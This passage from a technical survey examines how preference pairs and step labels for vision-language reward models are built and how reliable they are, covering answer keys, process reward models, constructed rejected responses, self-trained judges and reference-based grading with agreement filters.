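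Rejecting unreadable answers can help a model follow instructions. InternVL2-8B improved by 4.1 points on IFEval, a text-only instruction-following test, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the rejected responses that had ignored the required format. But a reward model learns little about reasoning from labels that reflect whether a response followed the format.

Using a model to extract answers avoids many of these failures, as long as the model can't copy from the key. An early version of the audit by Degtiarev and colleagues mistakenly filled in model answers from the key. When they corrected this, the number of questions on which all models disagreed with the key rose elevenfold.

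### When the key is wrong

If the key for the triangle problem listed 30°, the misreading would be labelled chosen and the correct derivation rejected. Few audits have had people solve the questions again, so how often this happens is uncertain.

Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions among the 1,500 in MMStar (8.9%) on which all readable answers from three models agreed with each other and contradicted the key. These are candidates for review, and some will be mistakes that the models share. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% if their answers had been unrelated. The candidates were most frequent in fine-grained perception, at 14.4%, and less frequent in mathematics and logical reasoning, at 4.4–6.8%. Keys for hard reasoning questions may therefore be more accurate than the overall figure suggests.

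In human checks on other sets, the share of faulty questions varied widely. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) had markers answer its primary-school problems again, then dropped 34 of 745 because the markers didn't agree on an answer and another ten because of faulty images or wording, about 6% in total. In *SAFIRE* (2026), a manual audit of 2,800 questions on images of fire and smoke found errors in 12.9%. *DatBench* discarded 42% of one set of driving questions as mislabelled or impossible to answer from the image.

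The evidence on MathVista and MMMU is thinner. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) recomputed the answers to 17 yes/no questions in MathVista from the bar sizes in the charts, and 16 matched the key. The one mismatch could be an error in either the key or the measurement, and 17 simple questions are weak evidence about the other 983. *JMMMU-Pro* corrected two faulty items in a Japanese set partly translated from MMMU, but its team did not conduct a full audit.

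A wrong answer in the key produces wrong labels only when some samples match it. If every sample gives the true answer, none matches the key and the question yields no pair. Suppose a model gives the true answer 70% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the three other options, one of which is in the key. Then 10% of its solutions match the key and 90% don't, and seven in nine of the non-matching solutions are correct. About 78% of the pairs from that question would be reversed, and the rest would compare two wrong answers.

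### Labelling single steps

The main repair keeps the key but applies it to each step of a solution. Wang, Gao and colleagues used it to train VisualPRM, a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution separately and then combines the scores. To label a step, they had a model continue the solution from that point 16 times and counted how many continuations reached the answer in the key:

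score of step i = continuations from step i that reach the keyed answer / 16

A step counted as correct if its score was above zero, so one successful continuation was enough. Labelling four solutions per question, each with at most 12 steps, produced about 400,000 solutions with two million labelled steps. This took around 32 million continuations.

The table shows how the method might label the misreading of the triangle problem, with invented counts.

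| Step | Continuations that reach 70° | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The angles of a triangle add up to 180°. | 13 of 16 | Correct |
| The diagram gives 110° for the angle at C. | 1 of 16 | Correct |
| The angle at B is 180 − 40 − 110 = 30°. | 0 of 16 | Incorrect |

The number of continuations that reach the right answer drops from 13 to 1 at the misreading, the step with the actual mistake. But because one continuation looked at the diagram again and recovered, the misreading is still labelled correct, and the subtraction after it is labelled as the mistake.

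The solution based on a guess that two sides are equal does even better. Nearly every continuation from "AB and AC look equal" will split the remaining 140° in half and reach 70°, so the unsupported step gets an almost perfect score. Labelling by continuation finds steps that lead away from the right answer but misses unjustified steps that lead to it, the same problem that makes answer matching unreliable.

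The method is even less reliable on multiple-choice questions. If 16 continuations guess at random after a fatal mistake on a four-option question, at least one will be correct 99% of the time. About 10% of the steps in the training data are labelled "incorrect", but the true share of incorrect steps may be considerably higher.

Wang and colleagues found that a stricter threshold made VisualPRM slightly worse. When they required a score above 0.25, the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model whose answers VisualPRM selected fell from 41.1 to 40.0. A likely explanation is that stricter thresholds mislabel more of the correct steps in hard questions. If a model reaches the right answer only 10% of the time from a correct step, all 16 continuations fail 19% of the time. A threshold of 0.125, which requires at least three successes, would mislabel 79% of such steps.

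Problems with answer matching also affect the step labels. One example in the appendix to *VisualPRM* asks for the date in a letter that contains "11/20". After the step that finds this date, nine of 16 continuations reach the keyed answer, yet the final line, "11/20", scores zero. The key probably writes the date in another form. The dataset includes the document and general questions that MMPR excluded from answer matching because of this problem.

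### Checking the step labels against people

To test process reward models, Wang and colleagues also built VisualProcessBench, with 2,866 solutions to questions from MMMU, MathVerse and three other mathematics sets. Thirteen people with university degrees labelled 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. They could see the answer key and skip questions they didn't understand, and the researchers reviewed about a tenth of the work. The annotators marked 32% of the non-neutral steps as incorrect, three times the share in the automatic labels, although the questions and the models that wrote the solutions were different.

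The work took 39 person-days at about $37 per person-day, or roughly $1,440 in total. At the same rate, labelling all two million training steps by hand would take 2,900 person-days and cost around $107,000, which is a lot for a research group but not for a large developer. The estimate depends on very low pay and on finding enough annotators who can follow the questions.

The benchmark scores models by macro F1, the average of their F1 scores on correct and incorrect steps. Each F1 score combines the share of steps of that type that the model finds with the share of its verdicts of that type that are right. Random guessing scores 50. VisualPRM scored 62.0, against 60.3 for GPT-4o and 62.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. InternVL2.5-8B, prompted as a judge, scored 48.0 because it called almost every step correct. Its F1 was 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones.

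VisualPRM's modest score is partly due to a correct step being defined differently in the human annotations and the automatic labels. One problem in the benchmark asks for the largest sum of two numbers made from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The solution chooses 54 and 32 and adds them to get 86, but 52 + 43 gives 95. The annotators marked the choice of numbers as incorrect and the addition as correct. Labelling by continuations would usually mark the addition as incorrect too, because the solution already uses the wrong numbers. A model that learned the automatic labels perfectly would still disagree with the annotators on such steps.

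Step labels nevertheless improve the selection of answers. To compare with VisualPRM, Wang and colleagues trained a second reward model on nearly the same data, but with one label per solution instead of one per step. They used both models to choose among solutions by InternVL2.5-8B on seven benchmarks, where it averaged 32.8 with a single attempt. With eight solutions, a majority vote over final answers scored 38.8, the whole-solution model 39.7 and VisualPRM 41.2. With 128 solutions, the scores were 40.9, 39.7 and 44.0. Voting alone therefore gave most of the improvement at eight solutions, but only VisualPRM kept a clear lead over voting at 128.

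Using the scores for finer comparisons is harder. Wang and colleagues also tried labelling each step by whether it raised or lowered the success rate from the previous step. This version scored only 55.0 on VisualProcessBench. With 16 continuations, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so many of the changes between neighbouring steps are noise.

Later work has improved modestly on these results. *Athena* (2025) reports a process reward model with seven billion parameters that beats VisualPRM by 3.9 points on the benchmark. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports a three-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as GPT-4o, despite being trained only on elementary mathematics. In October 2026, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026)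 compared several training methods on an updated version of the VisualPRM data. The best method scored 62.23, which was 2.44 points above standard training. This score isn't comparable with VisualPRM's 62.0 because it uses a version of F1 that pools all steps.

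## Pairs whose order is known from how they were made

When an answer key can't show which response is better, a developer can damage a copy of a response to create a worse one, then mark the copy as rejected. The label is right as long as the damage makes the copy worse, even if the original contains mistakes, so no one has to know the correct answer.

### Finishing a response without the image

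Wang and colleagues made about 750,000 of MMPR's pairs this way, with a method they call dropout next-token prediction. An InternVL2 model answers a question about an image. The developer cuts the answer in half, and InternVL2-8B finishes the first half without the image. If M₀ stands for the model's probabilities, the two responses are

chosen = start + end, where end ~ M₀( · | question, image, start)

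rejected = start + new end, where new end ~ M₀( · | question, start)

The only difference is the missing image. Without it, the model has to rely on what such pictures usually contain, so the new ending tends to mention things that aren't in the image. Wang and colleagues assume that the new ending will contain more of these errors than the original, but the procedure doesn't check this for individual pairs.

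One of the paper's sample pairs is so close that a careful reader might call it a tie. The question asks where the woman in a picture is, and both responses place her in a public park because of the grass, the trees and the other people. The chosen response then describes the style of the bench, while the rejected one argues that a private garden would be less likely to have shared seating.

The method uses an average of 571 tokens per pair on the M3CoT questions. RLAIF-V uses 993, because a model has to split each response into single claims and verify each one.

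To compare the two methods, Wang and colleagues kept RLAIF-V's questions and chosen responses and replaced only the rejected ones. They did the same with POVID, STIC and SeVa, which rely at least partly on corrupted images. They then trained InternVL2-8B on each version. The table shows the percentage of each model's responses that contained hallucinations on two tests.

| Source of the rejected responses | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
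|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4 | 40.6 |
| POVID | 10.5 | 38.5 |
| STIC | 9.4 | 37.5 |
| SeVa | 9.1 | 39.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3 | 32.3 |
| Dropout next-token prediction | 7.6 | 31.3 |

The last two methods perform almost equally well, differing by one response on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions. Wang and colleagues think the corrupted images did worse because models rarely see such images in training and respond to them with text that is too obviously bad.

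Where the response is cut matters for the same reason. When the rejected response kept only the first quarter of the original, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 7.6% to 9.3%. When it kept three quarters, the rate was 11.6%, probably because the two responses were then too similar.

The chosen responses are also longer, averaging 211 tokens against 171 for the rejected ones. If the original response is cut halfway, the ending written without the image is almost 40% shorter than the original ending. A reward model could do well on these pairs by favouring the longer response, but that would lower its accuracy on MMPR's answer-key pairs, where the rejected responses are longer on average.

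Both tests in the table measure hallucination, and the method has a particular difficulty with reasoning. Suppose the first sentence of the exterior-angle solution to the triangle problem gives the angles 40° and 110° from the diagram. If the cut comes after that sentence, the model has the information it needs and will probably finish with the correct 70°, so the rejected response in the pair is a correct solution. If the cut comes earlier, the model has to make up the angles, and the rejected solution is wrong because the model lacked the diagram, not because it made a mistake in geometry. Wang and colleagues had some responses open with background knowledge or a description of the image so that the new endings wouldn't be too poor. On a mathematics problem, the same opening makes it more likely that both responses are right.

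*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) describes a variant for models that write long reasoning traces. The variant hides random parts of the image and has the model write the whole solution from what remains. The model reasons coherently from guessed details, so it can misread the diagram at the first step and carry the error through to the answer. This is closer to the natural mistake with the 110° angle than an invented ending is. But if the mask doesn't cover the part of the diagram needed to solve the problem, the rejected solution may again be correct.

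### Planted errors and majority votes

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge entirely on pairs and verdicts it had produced itself. They started with Llama-3.2-11B, an open vision-language model from Meta, and roughly 100,000 questions about single images.

For captions and other long answers, the model rewrote a response, changing one or two details but keeping its length and style, and the rewritten text became the rejected response. In the paper's example, the original describes a busy downtown with glass skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys that reflect the afternoon sun. The altered version describes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys, whose brick fronts "absorb the evening moonlight". This changes well over two details. A judge could also pick the original without seeing the picture, since few suburbs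 have ten-storey colonial buildings and few people would write that brick absorbs moonlight.

For each question with a short answer, Lin and colleagues had the model write 16 responses. They used the most common answer as the chosen one and a randomly drawn different answer as the rejected one. They dropped questions on which fewer than five responses agreed.

A threshold of five matching answers out of 16 is easy to meet on multiple-choice questions. If a model guesses at random among four options, at least one option will get five or more guesses unless each gets exactly four, which happens only 1.5% of the time. With random guessing, the majority answer and the rejected answer are each right a quarter of the time, so the label is as likely to be reversed as correct.

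On questions with numerical answers, five matching guesses would be a rare coincidence. The bigger risk is a mistake that the model repeats. If the model misreads the 110° in nine of 16 solutions to the triangle problem and answers 30° each time, then 30° becomes the chosen answer and 70° may become the rejected one.

The judge then compared the responses in each pair and wrote out its reasons. To guard against position bias, Lin and colleagues kept a pair only if the verdict matched the constructed label with the responses shown in both orders. They fine-tuned the judge on the reasons and verdicts for those pairs, and repeated the cycle with the new judge until they had trained four versions.

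The share of pairs that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43%. A judge that chose at random in each order would pass 25%, so the untrained model was probably choosing the same position both times on many pairs. The filter can remove a wrong label only when the judge's choices don't match it. Since the judge started as the model that wrote the responses, a misreading that produced nine wrong answers out of 16 is likely to also cause errors in the judge's choices.

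The table shows the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, in percent. The average gives each category equal weight.

| Round | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.7 | 30.4 | 54.9 | 38.3 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 59.6 | 45.2 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 61.2 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 53.8 |

The judge's final average of 53.8% (the paper's abstract gives 51%) is about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53.6%, but random guessing would score 50%. The benchmark includes the general and hallucination pairs because small models consistently chose the wrong response, and after four rounds the judge was right on about half of them. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the judge no longer consistently choosing the wrong response, without having learned to recognise the right one.

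The results on Multimodal RewardBench are better evidence of learning, since accuracy on its visual-question pairs rose from 56.5% to 68.9%. Reasoning improved only slightly on both benchmarks. The judge got about 15 more of the 318 reasoning pairs right on VL-RewardBench, and its reasoning score on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 51.7% to 53.1%. Lin and colleagues also used scores on both benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so the final figures are somewhat inflated.

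The work took about 400 GPU hours. Lin and colleagues estimate that equivalent human annotation would cost between $500,000 and $1 million, or $5 to $10 per question. Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers 30 cents per comparison, though for much easier material.

### Why majority votes beat the answer key

The short-answer questions came from datasets with answer keys, so Lin and colleagues could also build pairs by matching responses to the key. Judges trained on the majority-vote pairs did better than judges trained on these pairs, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's visual questions. This is surprising because the model's majority answer will be wrong far more often than the key.

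One reason is that the majority-vote set was larger. The judge agreed with its labels more often, so more of its pairs passed the filter in each round. When Lin and colleagues cut the majority-vote set to the size of the answer-key set, its advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

To explain the remaining advantage, Lin and colleagues suggest that a judge can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In their example, two responses transcribe a long number from an image, and one gets the digits wrong. The judge picks the correct response but praises its description of the font and never mentions the digits. They suppose that majority voting removes more such judgements, but say they can't verify this.

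It isn't clear why it would. The filter checks only whether the verdict matches the label, so the judgement about the font would pass however the label was made.

A simpler explanation is the choice of questions. When the majority is right, both methods mark the correct answer as chosen and produce similar pairs. They differ on questions the model usually gets wrong. On those questions, the chosen response in an answer-key pair is a rare correct answer, often a lucky guess, and the judge has to prefer it to an answer that the same model tends to favour. Few of these judgements pass the filter, and some that do are right by luck and give poor reasons.

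The five-answer threshold adds to the difference because Lin and colleagues describe it only for majority votes. A fairer comparison would use only answer-key pairs from questions where at least five responses match the key.

Majority voting also can't teach a judge that the model's usual answer is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders in reinforcement learning, concludes that rewards a model generates for itself stay limited by the answers it already tends to give unless developers add external verification. Where an answer key exists, the result gives developers good reason to drop questions the model hardly ever solves, but little reason to stop using the key.

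### Changing one fact in a caption

A developer can also plant errors without a model. Li, Fan and colleagues made the pairs for their unsupervised reward models by applying simple text edits to human-written web captions. Most edits change a word that gives a colour, number, size or position. Others reorder the sentences, add the end of another image's caption, or replace the whole caption with another image's. A single processor core produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

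Their scorer reads one intermediate layer of a frozen Qwen3-VL model. It averages the activations hₜ over the response's T tokens and multiplies the average by a list of weights w:

score = w · (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

Training adjusts only w, which has 2,048 numbers in the version built on the two-billion-parameter model. Li, Fan and colleagues used human labels only to choose the layer, by comparing scores on Multimodal RewardBench. On the four-billion-parameter model, the best layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer.

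The largest version, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o. It was right on 81.0% of the hallucination pairs and 66.3% of the reasoning pairs, but only 47.5% of the general ones.

Li, Fan and colleagues also compared the edited captions with RLAIF-V, whose pairs come from models checking single claims. With 15,000 pairs of each kind, the scorer trained on edits scored 3 to 4 points higher on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench and 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench. But the captions are longer, so that scorer trained on more than twice as much text. When the researchers also trained the language model's weights, the RLAIF-V pairs gave 61.3% on the main Multimodal RewardBench categories, compared with 58.4% for the small scorer trained on edits. The edits may therefore be better only when the underlying model's weights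 are fixed.

The method failed when a model wrote the rejected text. Li, Fan and colleagues trained one scorer to prefer a human caption to a model's caption of the same image. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. In all four captioning tests, the captions it selected mentioned more objects that were not in the image than randomly selected captions did. The scorer had learned to distinguish human writing from model writing, which does not help it compare two responses written by models.

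A second scorer, trained to prefer a model's caption to an edited copy, scored 68.9% and did as well as one trained on edited human captions. Model-written text is therefore harmless when both responses in a pair have the same author.

### Spotting the edit instead of the mistake

The failure with human captions is an extreme case of a weakness that all constructed pairs share. The label says that one response is better, but training rewards any feature that separates the two groups. Li, Fan and colleagues show that, with unlimited flexibility and under some simplifying assumptions, a scorer trained on their edits would converge to

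score(response) = (1/β) × log( p(response) / q(response) ) + constant

Here p is the probability of the response among real captions for the image and question, q is its probability among edited ones, and β is a constant set in training. A response scores well if it looks unlike an edited caption. The formula doesn't measure how wrong a response is.

Length is one feature that can dominate what a model learns from these pairs. Word swaps leave the length unchanged, but some of the other edits shorten a caption, so the rejected captions are about 5% shorter on average. The two-billion and eight-billion versions trained on the same pairs but developed opposite preferences about length. On Multimodal RewardBench's safety and bias pairs, where the label correlates with length, the two-billion version scored 99.8% and the eight-billion version 18.7%.

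Getting better at spotting edits didn't make the scorer a better judge either. When Li, Fan and colleagues changed every word they could in a caption, about 14 on average, instead of just one, the share of new edited captions the scorer recognised rose from 82.0% to 99.6%, but its benchmark scores moved by less than a point.

They also trained two scorers on different parts of the same collection of edits, sorted using CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. The first scorer got the edits that lowered CLIP's rating most, and the second got edits that didn't lower it. On the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the two nearly tied, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench, the first scorer was 6.4 points ahead on the hallucination pairs (78.4% against 72.0%) but 6.6 points behind on the reasoning pairs (56.8% against 63.4%).

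The tied score alone gives no reason to prefer either scorer, but one is clearly better at catching false descriptions. The reasoning gap is less certain because it amounts to about 21 pairs. The cause of the difference is also uncertain. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, so it missed many of the edits simply because they were near the end.

Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to Best-of-N selection. When choosing among 16 answers from a larger model to each of 500 hard questions, the two-billion-parameter scorer beat the higher-ranked eight-billion-parameter one by 3.6 points. On a smaller model's answers to the same questions, the eight-billion scorer led by 2.0 points. Training on edits added little on the larger model's answers, where the two-billion scorer reached 77.6% and an untrained method that picks the answer to which Qwen3-VL assigns the highest probability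 reached 76.0%.

The results for captions were weaker still. Of the model's default captions, 35% to 40% mentioned an object that was not present, and choosing captions with the scorers trained on edits did not lower that share. A perfect selector could have lowered it to between 6% and 9%.

When Li, Fan and colleagues planted an error in a copy of a caption, every scorer ranked the original above the copy at least 93% of the time. When an edit kept the caption true, the two-billion-parameter scorer preferred the original only 51% of the time and the eight-billion-parameter one 29%, so the scorers were not simply rejecting edited text. They could tell that a false detail makes a caption worse than the original, but not which of 16 captions, each with its own mistakes, is the most truthful. A selector needs to compare different captions in this way, and pairs made by editing one response don't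 test that ability.

### Why reasoning errors are harder to plant

Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *VL-GENRM*, had a weak vision-language model write flawed responses and used an object detector to confirm that the responses mentioned things absent from the image. When the weak model's response was acceptable, they made a flawed one by changing two objects in the chosen response. The table shows VL-RewardBench results, in percentages, for their judge and those of Lin and colleagues and of Li, Fan and colleagues, before and after training on constructed pairs.

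| Judge | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-3.2-11B | 30.4 → 51.4 | 54.9 → 59.6 |
| Li, Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B | 59.8 → 76.2 | 52.7 → 58.7 |
| Li, Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.4 → 76.5 | 56.1 → 63.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen-VL-7B | 53.6 → 82.4 | 69.8 → 58.8 |

Every judge improved far more on hallucination than on reasoning, and the last one got worse at reasoning. The starting figures for the last three come from the same models judging without this training, possibly in a somewhat different format. The VL-GENRM judge's reasoning score also fell during training, from 62.3% after the first stage to 57.9% two rounds later, while its hallucination score rose from 78.5% to 83.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the object detector, which helps with identifying what is in a picture but not with reasoning abstractly about it.

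VL-RewardBench slightly favours judges trained on planted errors, because some of its hallucination pairs come from POVID and also contain planted errors.

But there is also a reason to expect the gap, since the claims in a description hardly depend on each other. If someone changes "red fence" to "blue fence" in a caption, the rest of the caption stays true, so the copy is worse in exactly one place.

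The steps of a solution depend on each other, so changing one can make the solution contradict itself. If someone edits the exterior-angle solution so that 110° is the interior angle at C, but leaves the next line, which subtracts 40 from 110, a judge can notice the contradiction without looking at the diagram. To avoid this, a model would have to rewrite every later step, and it could add further mistakes or undo the planted one. Lin and colleagues used majority votes for short-answer questions partly because they thought changing details can't simulate errors in logic.

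Even realistic planted errors may not prepare a model for natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small text-only models on multiplication and sudoku. They inserted wrong steps into a fifth of the worked solutions and followed each with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. One model recognised 94% of planted errors in sudoku, but only 8% of the errors a model had made on its own. Another recognised 83% of planted errors in multiplication, but only 20% of natural ones.

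The error generator could produce realistic mistakes. For at least 95% of the natural multiplication mistakes that Wu and colleagues checked, it produced exactly the same wrong line within 10,000 attempts. The models still seem to have missed something about when such mistakes occur. They had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were correcting unfinished solutions, so larger judges that compare two complete solutions may do better.

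Making clean errors in visual reasoning also takes a lot of checking. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can diagnose mistakes. GPT-5 planted a single error in each of 10,000 solutions to questions from MMMU, MathVerse and similar sets, and twenty professors and doctoral students inspected them over 23 days. Three rounds of inspection passed 3,148 solutions, and a further check of clarity and coherence left 1,997.

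Preference pairs don't need such a strict filter. The inspectors also discarded solutions when the type of error was ambiguous, but these solutions are still worse than correct ones. They also removed errors that were incoherent or irrelevant to the question, which is useful for preference pairs because a judge could learn to spot such errors without following the reasoning. Of the errors that remained, 32% were misreadings of the image, 44% were misapplied knowledge, and only 12% (234) were faults in the reasoning itself.

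## Grading by a stronger model with references, rubrics and cross-checks

Realistic reasoning errors are hard to plant, so many developers leave the responses as the models wrote them and ask a stronger model which is better. This kind of grading produced VLFeedback, which supplied some of the pairs in VL-RewardBench, and the 113,000 examples used to train the LLaVA-Critic judge. Wang and colleagues at Skywork describe the LLaVA-Critic examples as scores for single responses and rankings of pairs, all by GPT-4o and often with its explanations. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, the grader had no reference answer (a correct answer to compare the responses with) for either dataset.

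Such labels seem to teach a judge little about reasoning. Wang and colleagues combined the LLaVA-Critic examples with other public pairs and dropped those with ambiguous labels. When a preliminary reward model gave a chosen response a low score, or scored it barely above the rejected one, they had GPT-4o write a replacement. They then added their 50,000 human comparisons of reasoning. The final reward model scored 80.0% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs but only 61.0% on its reasoning pairs, below the 63.0% that the model they started from had scored when prompted as a judge.

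### When the judge can't solve the question

A judge that mistakes the 110° in the triangle problem for an interior angle will work out 30° itself, and will then probably prefer the response with the same mistake. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters on text-only questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Analysts marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. The researchers then built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and recorded whether each judge could answer the question on its own.

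They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two verdicts are equally common and there are no ties, a kappa of 0.28 means 64% agreement and a kappa of 0.80 means 90%. The table shows results for three judges, each tested with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written solution as the reference.

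| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, a human reference raised its agreement from 0.28 to 0.80. Using its own wrong answer as the reference seems to have lowered agreement to 0.14, although the intervals around 0.28 and 0.14 overlap. The drop appeared for all five judges in the study.

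A model can write the references for a judge, provided they are correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using its checked answers as references gave agreement of 0.61, close to the 0.69 reached with human references. References with a deliberate mistake lowered agreement to 0.21, well below the 0.46 that judges reached with no reference, so a faulty answer key harms grading as well as matching.

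Krumdick and colleagues also conclude that a weak judge with a good reference beats a strong judge with a model-written one. This held for grading single responses, where Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.52. But when the judges compared pairs of responses, as preference labelling requires, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.64 to 0.56.

Judges may score higher on questions they can answer partly because of how researchers measure judging. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on single answers to text questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on questions it could answer and 32.7 on the others. But a judge that calls every answer correct has an F1 of 2s / (1 + s), where s is the share of answers that are correct, which gives 89 if 80% are correct and 33 if 20% are.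 Questions that one model can answer are often easy for other models too, so more of the answers being judged are correct, and even a judge that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones could show a similar gap. All 11 judges called too many answers correct. After controlling for whether the answer was correct, the researchers found only a weak correlation between solving a question and judging it in 25 of 33 cases.

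This objection largely doesn't apply to the pairs in *No Free Labels*, because a judge can't do well on them by approving everything. The human references also restored most of the agreement on the questions where it had been poor, so missing knowledge must explain much of the problem.

With images, a judge can also misread the picture. Krumdick and colleagues supplied full worked solutions, but most visual question sets offer only a final answer, which isn't enough for a judge to detect the guess at equal sides.

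A reference can also mislead when a question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looking for errors in summaries did no better with one correct summary as its only evidence than with no evidence (0.552 against 0.565, where chance is 0.5). On questions with one correct answer, a reference raised the same measure from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because a correct response repeats the reference. One sample answer is therefore a poor standard for grading a question such as what a chart implies for next year's budget.

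### How DT2IT-MRM grades responses

*DT2IT-MRM* (April 2026) built its pipeline around reference answers. It took questions and answers from existing training sets, including geometry and science problems with diagrams, and processed each question in five steps.

1. It picked one model at random from a pool of six, which ranged from seven-billion-parameter open models to GPT-5-chat, and sampled several responses from it.
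2. GPT-5.2 received all the responses together with the reference answer. It wrote its own answer, set a weight for each of six criteria, and scored every response from 0 to 10 on each criterion.
3. If all the responses scored low, a randomly chosen commercial model wrote a better one with the reference in view. If all scored high, the original model wrote worse ones from a copy of the image with added noise.
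4. GPT-5.2 scored each response again, this time without seeing the others.
5. The team kept a pair only if one response had the higher total both times.

Taking all the responses from one model prevents their style from revealing the label. Skywork runs this risk by replacing weak chosen responses with GPT-4o's. The *DT2IT-MRM* pipeline reintroduces some of the risk in its third step, when a commercial model adds a better response, although the team varies the model to limit the effect. A model that has the answer in advance may also work backwards from it and produce a correct final line with unconvincing reasoning.

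The six criteria are accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics. The total for a response is the weighted average

score = Σₘ wₘ × sₘ

where wₘ is the weight of criterion m and sₘ the score on it. Creativity and ethics get full marks when the question doesn't call for them.

None of the criteria covers whether each step follows from the one before. The grading prompt defines accuracy as the absence of claims that conflict with the image or the question. In the triangle problem, the response that says AB and AC look equal would count as accurate because the sides are equal. It could lose marks for completeness, which covers whether the response includes the necessary analysis, but a grader could easily miss the gap in reasoning.

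When GPT-5.2 scores responses separately, it may choose different weights for each one, so two equally good responses can get different totals. For example, a response that gets 6 for accuracy and 10 for everything else has a total of 8.0 if accuracy has a weight of 0.5, but 7.2 if the weight is 0.7. Fixing the weights once per question would prevent this.

The prompt also states that the reference may contain errors and instructs GPT-5.2 to examine the image carefully. This offers some protection against a wrong reference, but GPT-5.2 may also reject a correct one if it confidently misreads the image. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judge models often fail to follow a supplied answer that conflicts with the one they would give. The *DT2IT-MRM* ablations don't include a version without the reference, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

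### What agreement between two gradings is worth

The final step discards pairs that GPT-5.2 ordered differently in the two rounds. How much this improves the labels depends on whether the two gradings make the same mistakes. If each is right on a share p of pairs and their errors have correlation φ, then

share kept = p² + (1 − p)² + 2φp(1 − p)

accuracy of kept labels = (p² + φp(1 − p)) / share kept

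The table gives the results for two gradings that are each 80% accurate.

| Correlation of errors | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right | Wrong labels kept per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 68% | 94% | 40 |
| 0.39 | 80% | 87% | 102 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 83% | 152 |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 80% | 200 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 sentence pairs, each already labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

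Two passes of one model probably belong further down the table than two different models, at least for errors of perception and knowledge. GPT-5.2 uses the same weights, image and reference in both rounds. If it reads the 110° as an interior angle when it compares responses, it will probably do so again when it scores them one at a time. A mistake in the reference also affects both rounds.

Errors caused by the grading format are closer to independent. For example, a response can't gain from coming first in a list when GPT-5.2 grades it alone. *FairJudge* (2026) describes conflicts between single scores and direct comparisons as a common failure of model judges, so the filter has many errors to catch. In *DT2IT-MRM*, the filter cut the training set from 405,000 pairs to 337,000, and accuracy on VL-RewardBench still rose from 75.6% to 77.7%.

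A developer can't tell how accurate the remaining labels are from the share of pairs the filter kept, which was 83%. If the errors were independent and every discarded pair were a true disagreement, each grading would have to be 91% accurate, and 99% of the kept labels would be right. But two gradings that are each 80% accurate and tend to make the same mistakes can also agree on 83% of pairs, and then only 86% of the kept labels are right. To find out which case is closer, the developer would need competent people to label a sample of the kept pairs.

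### Repairing older datasets

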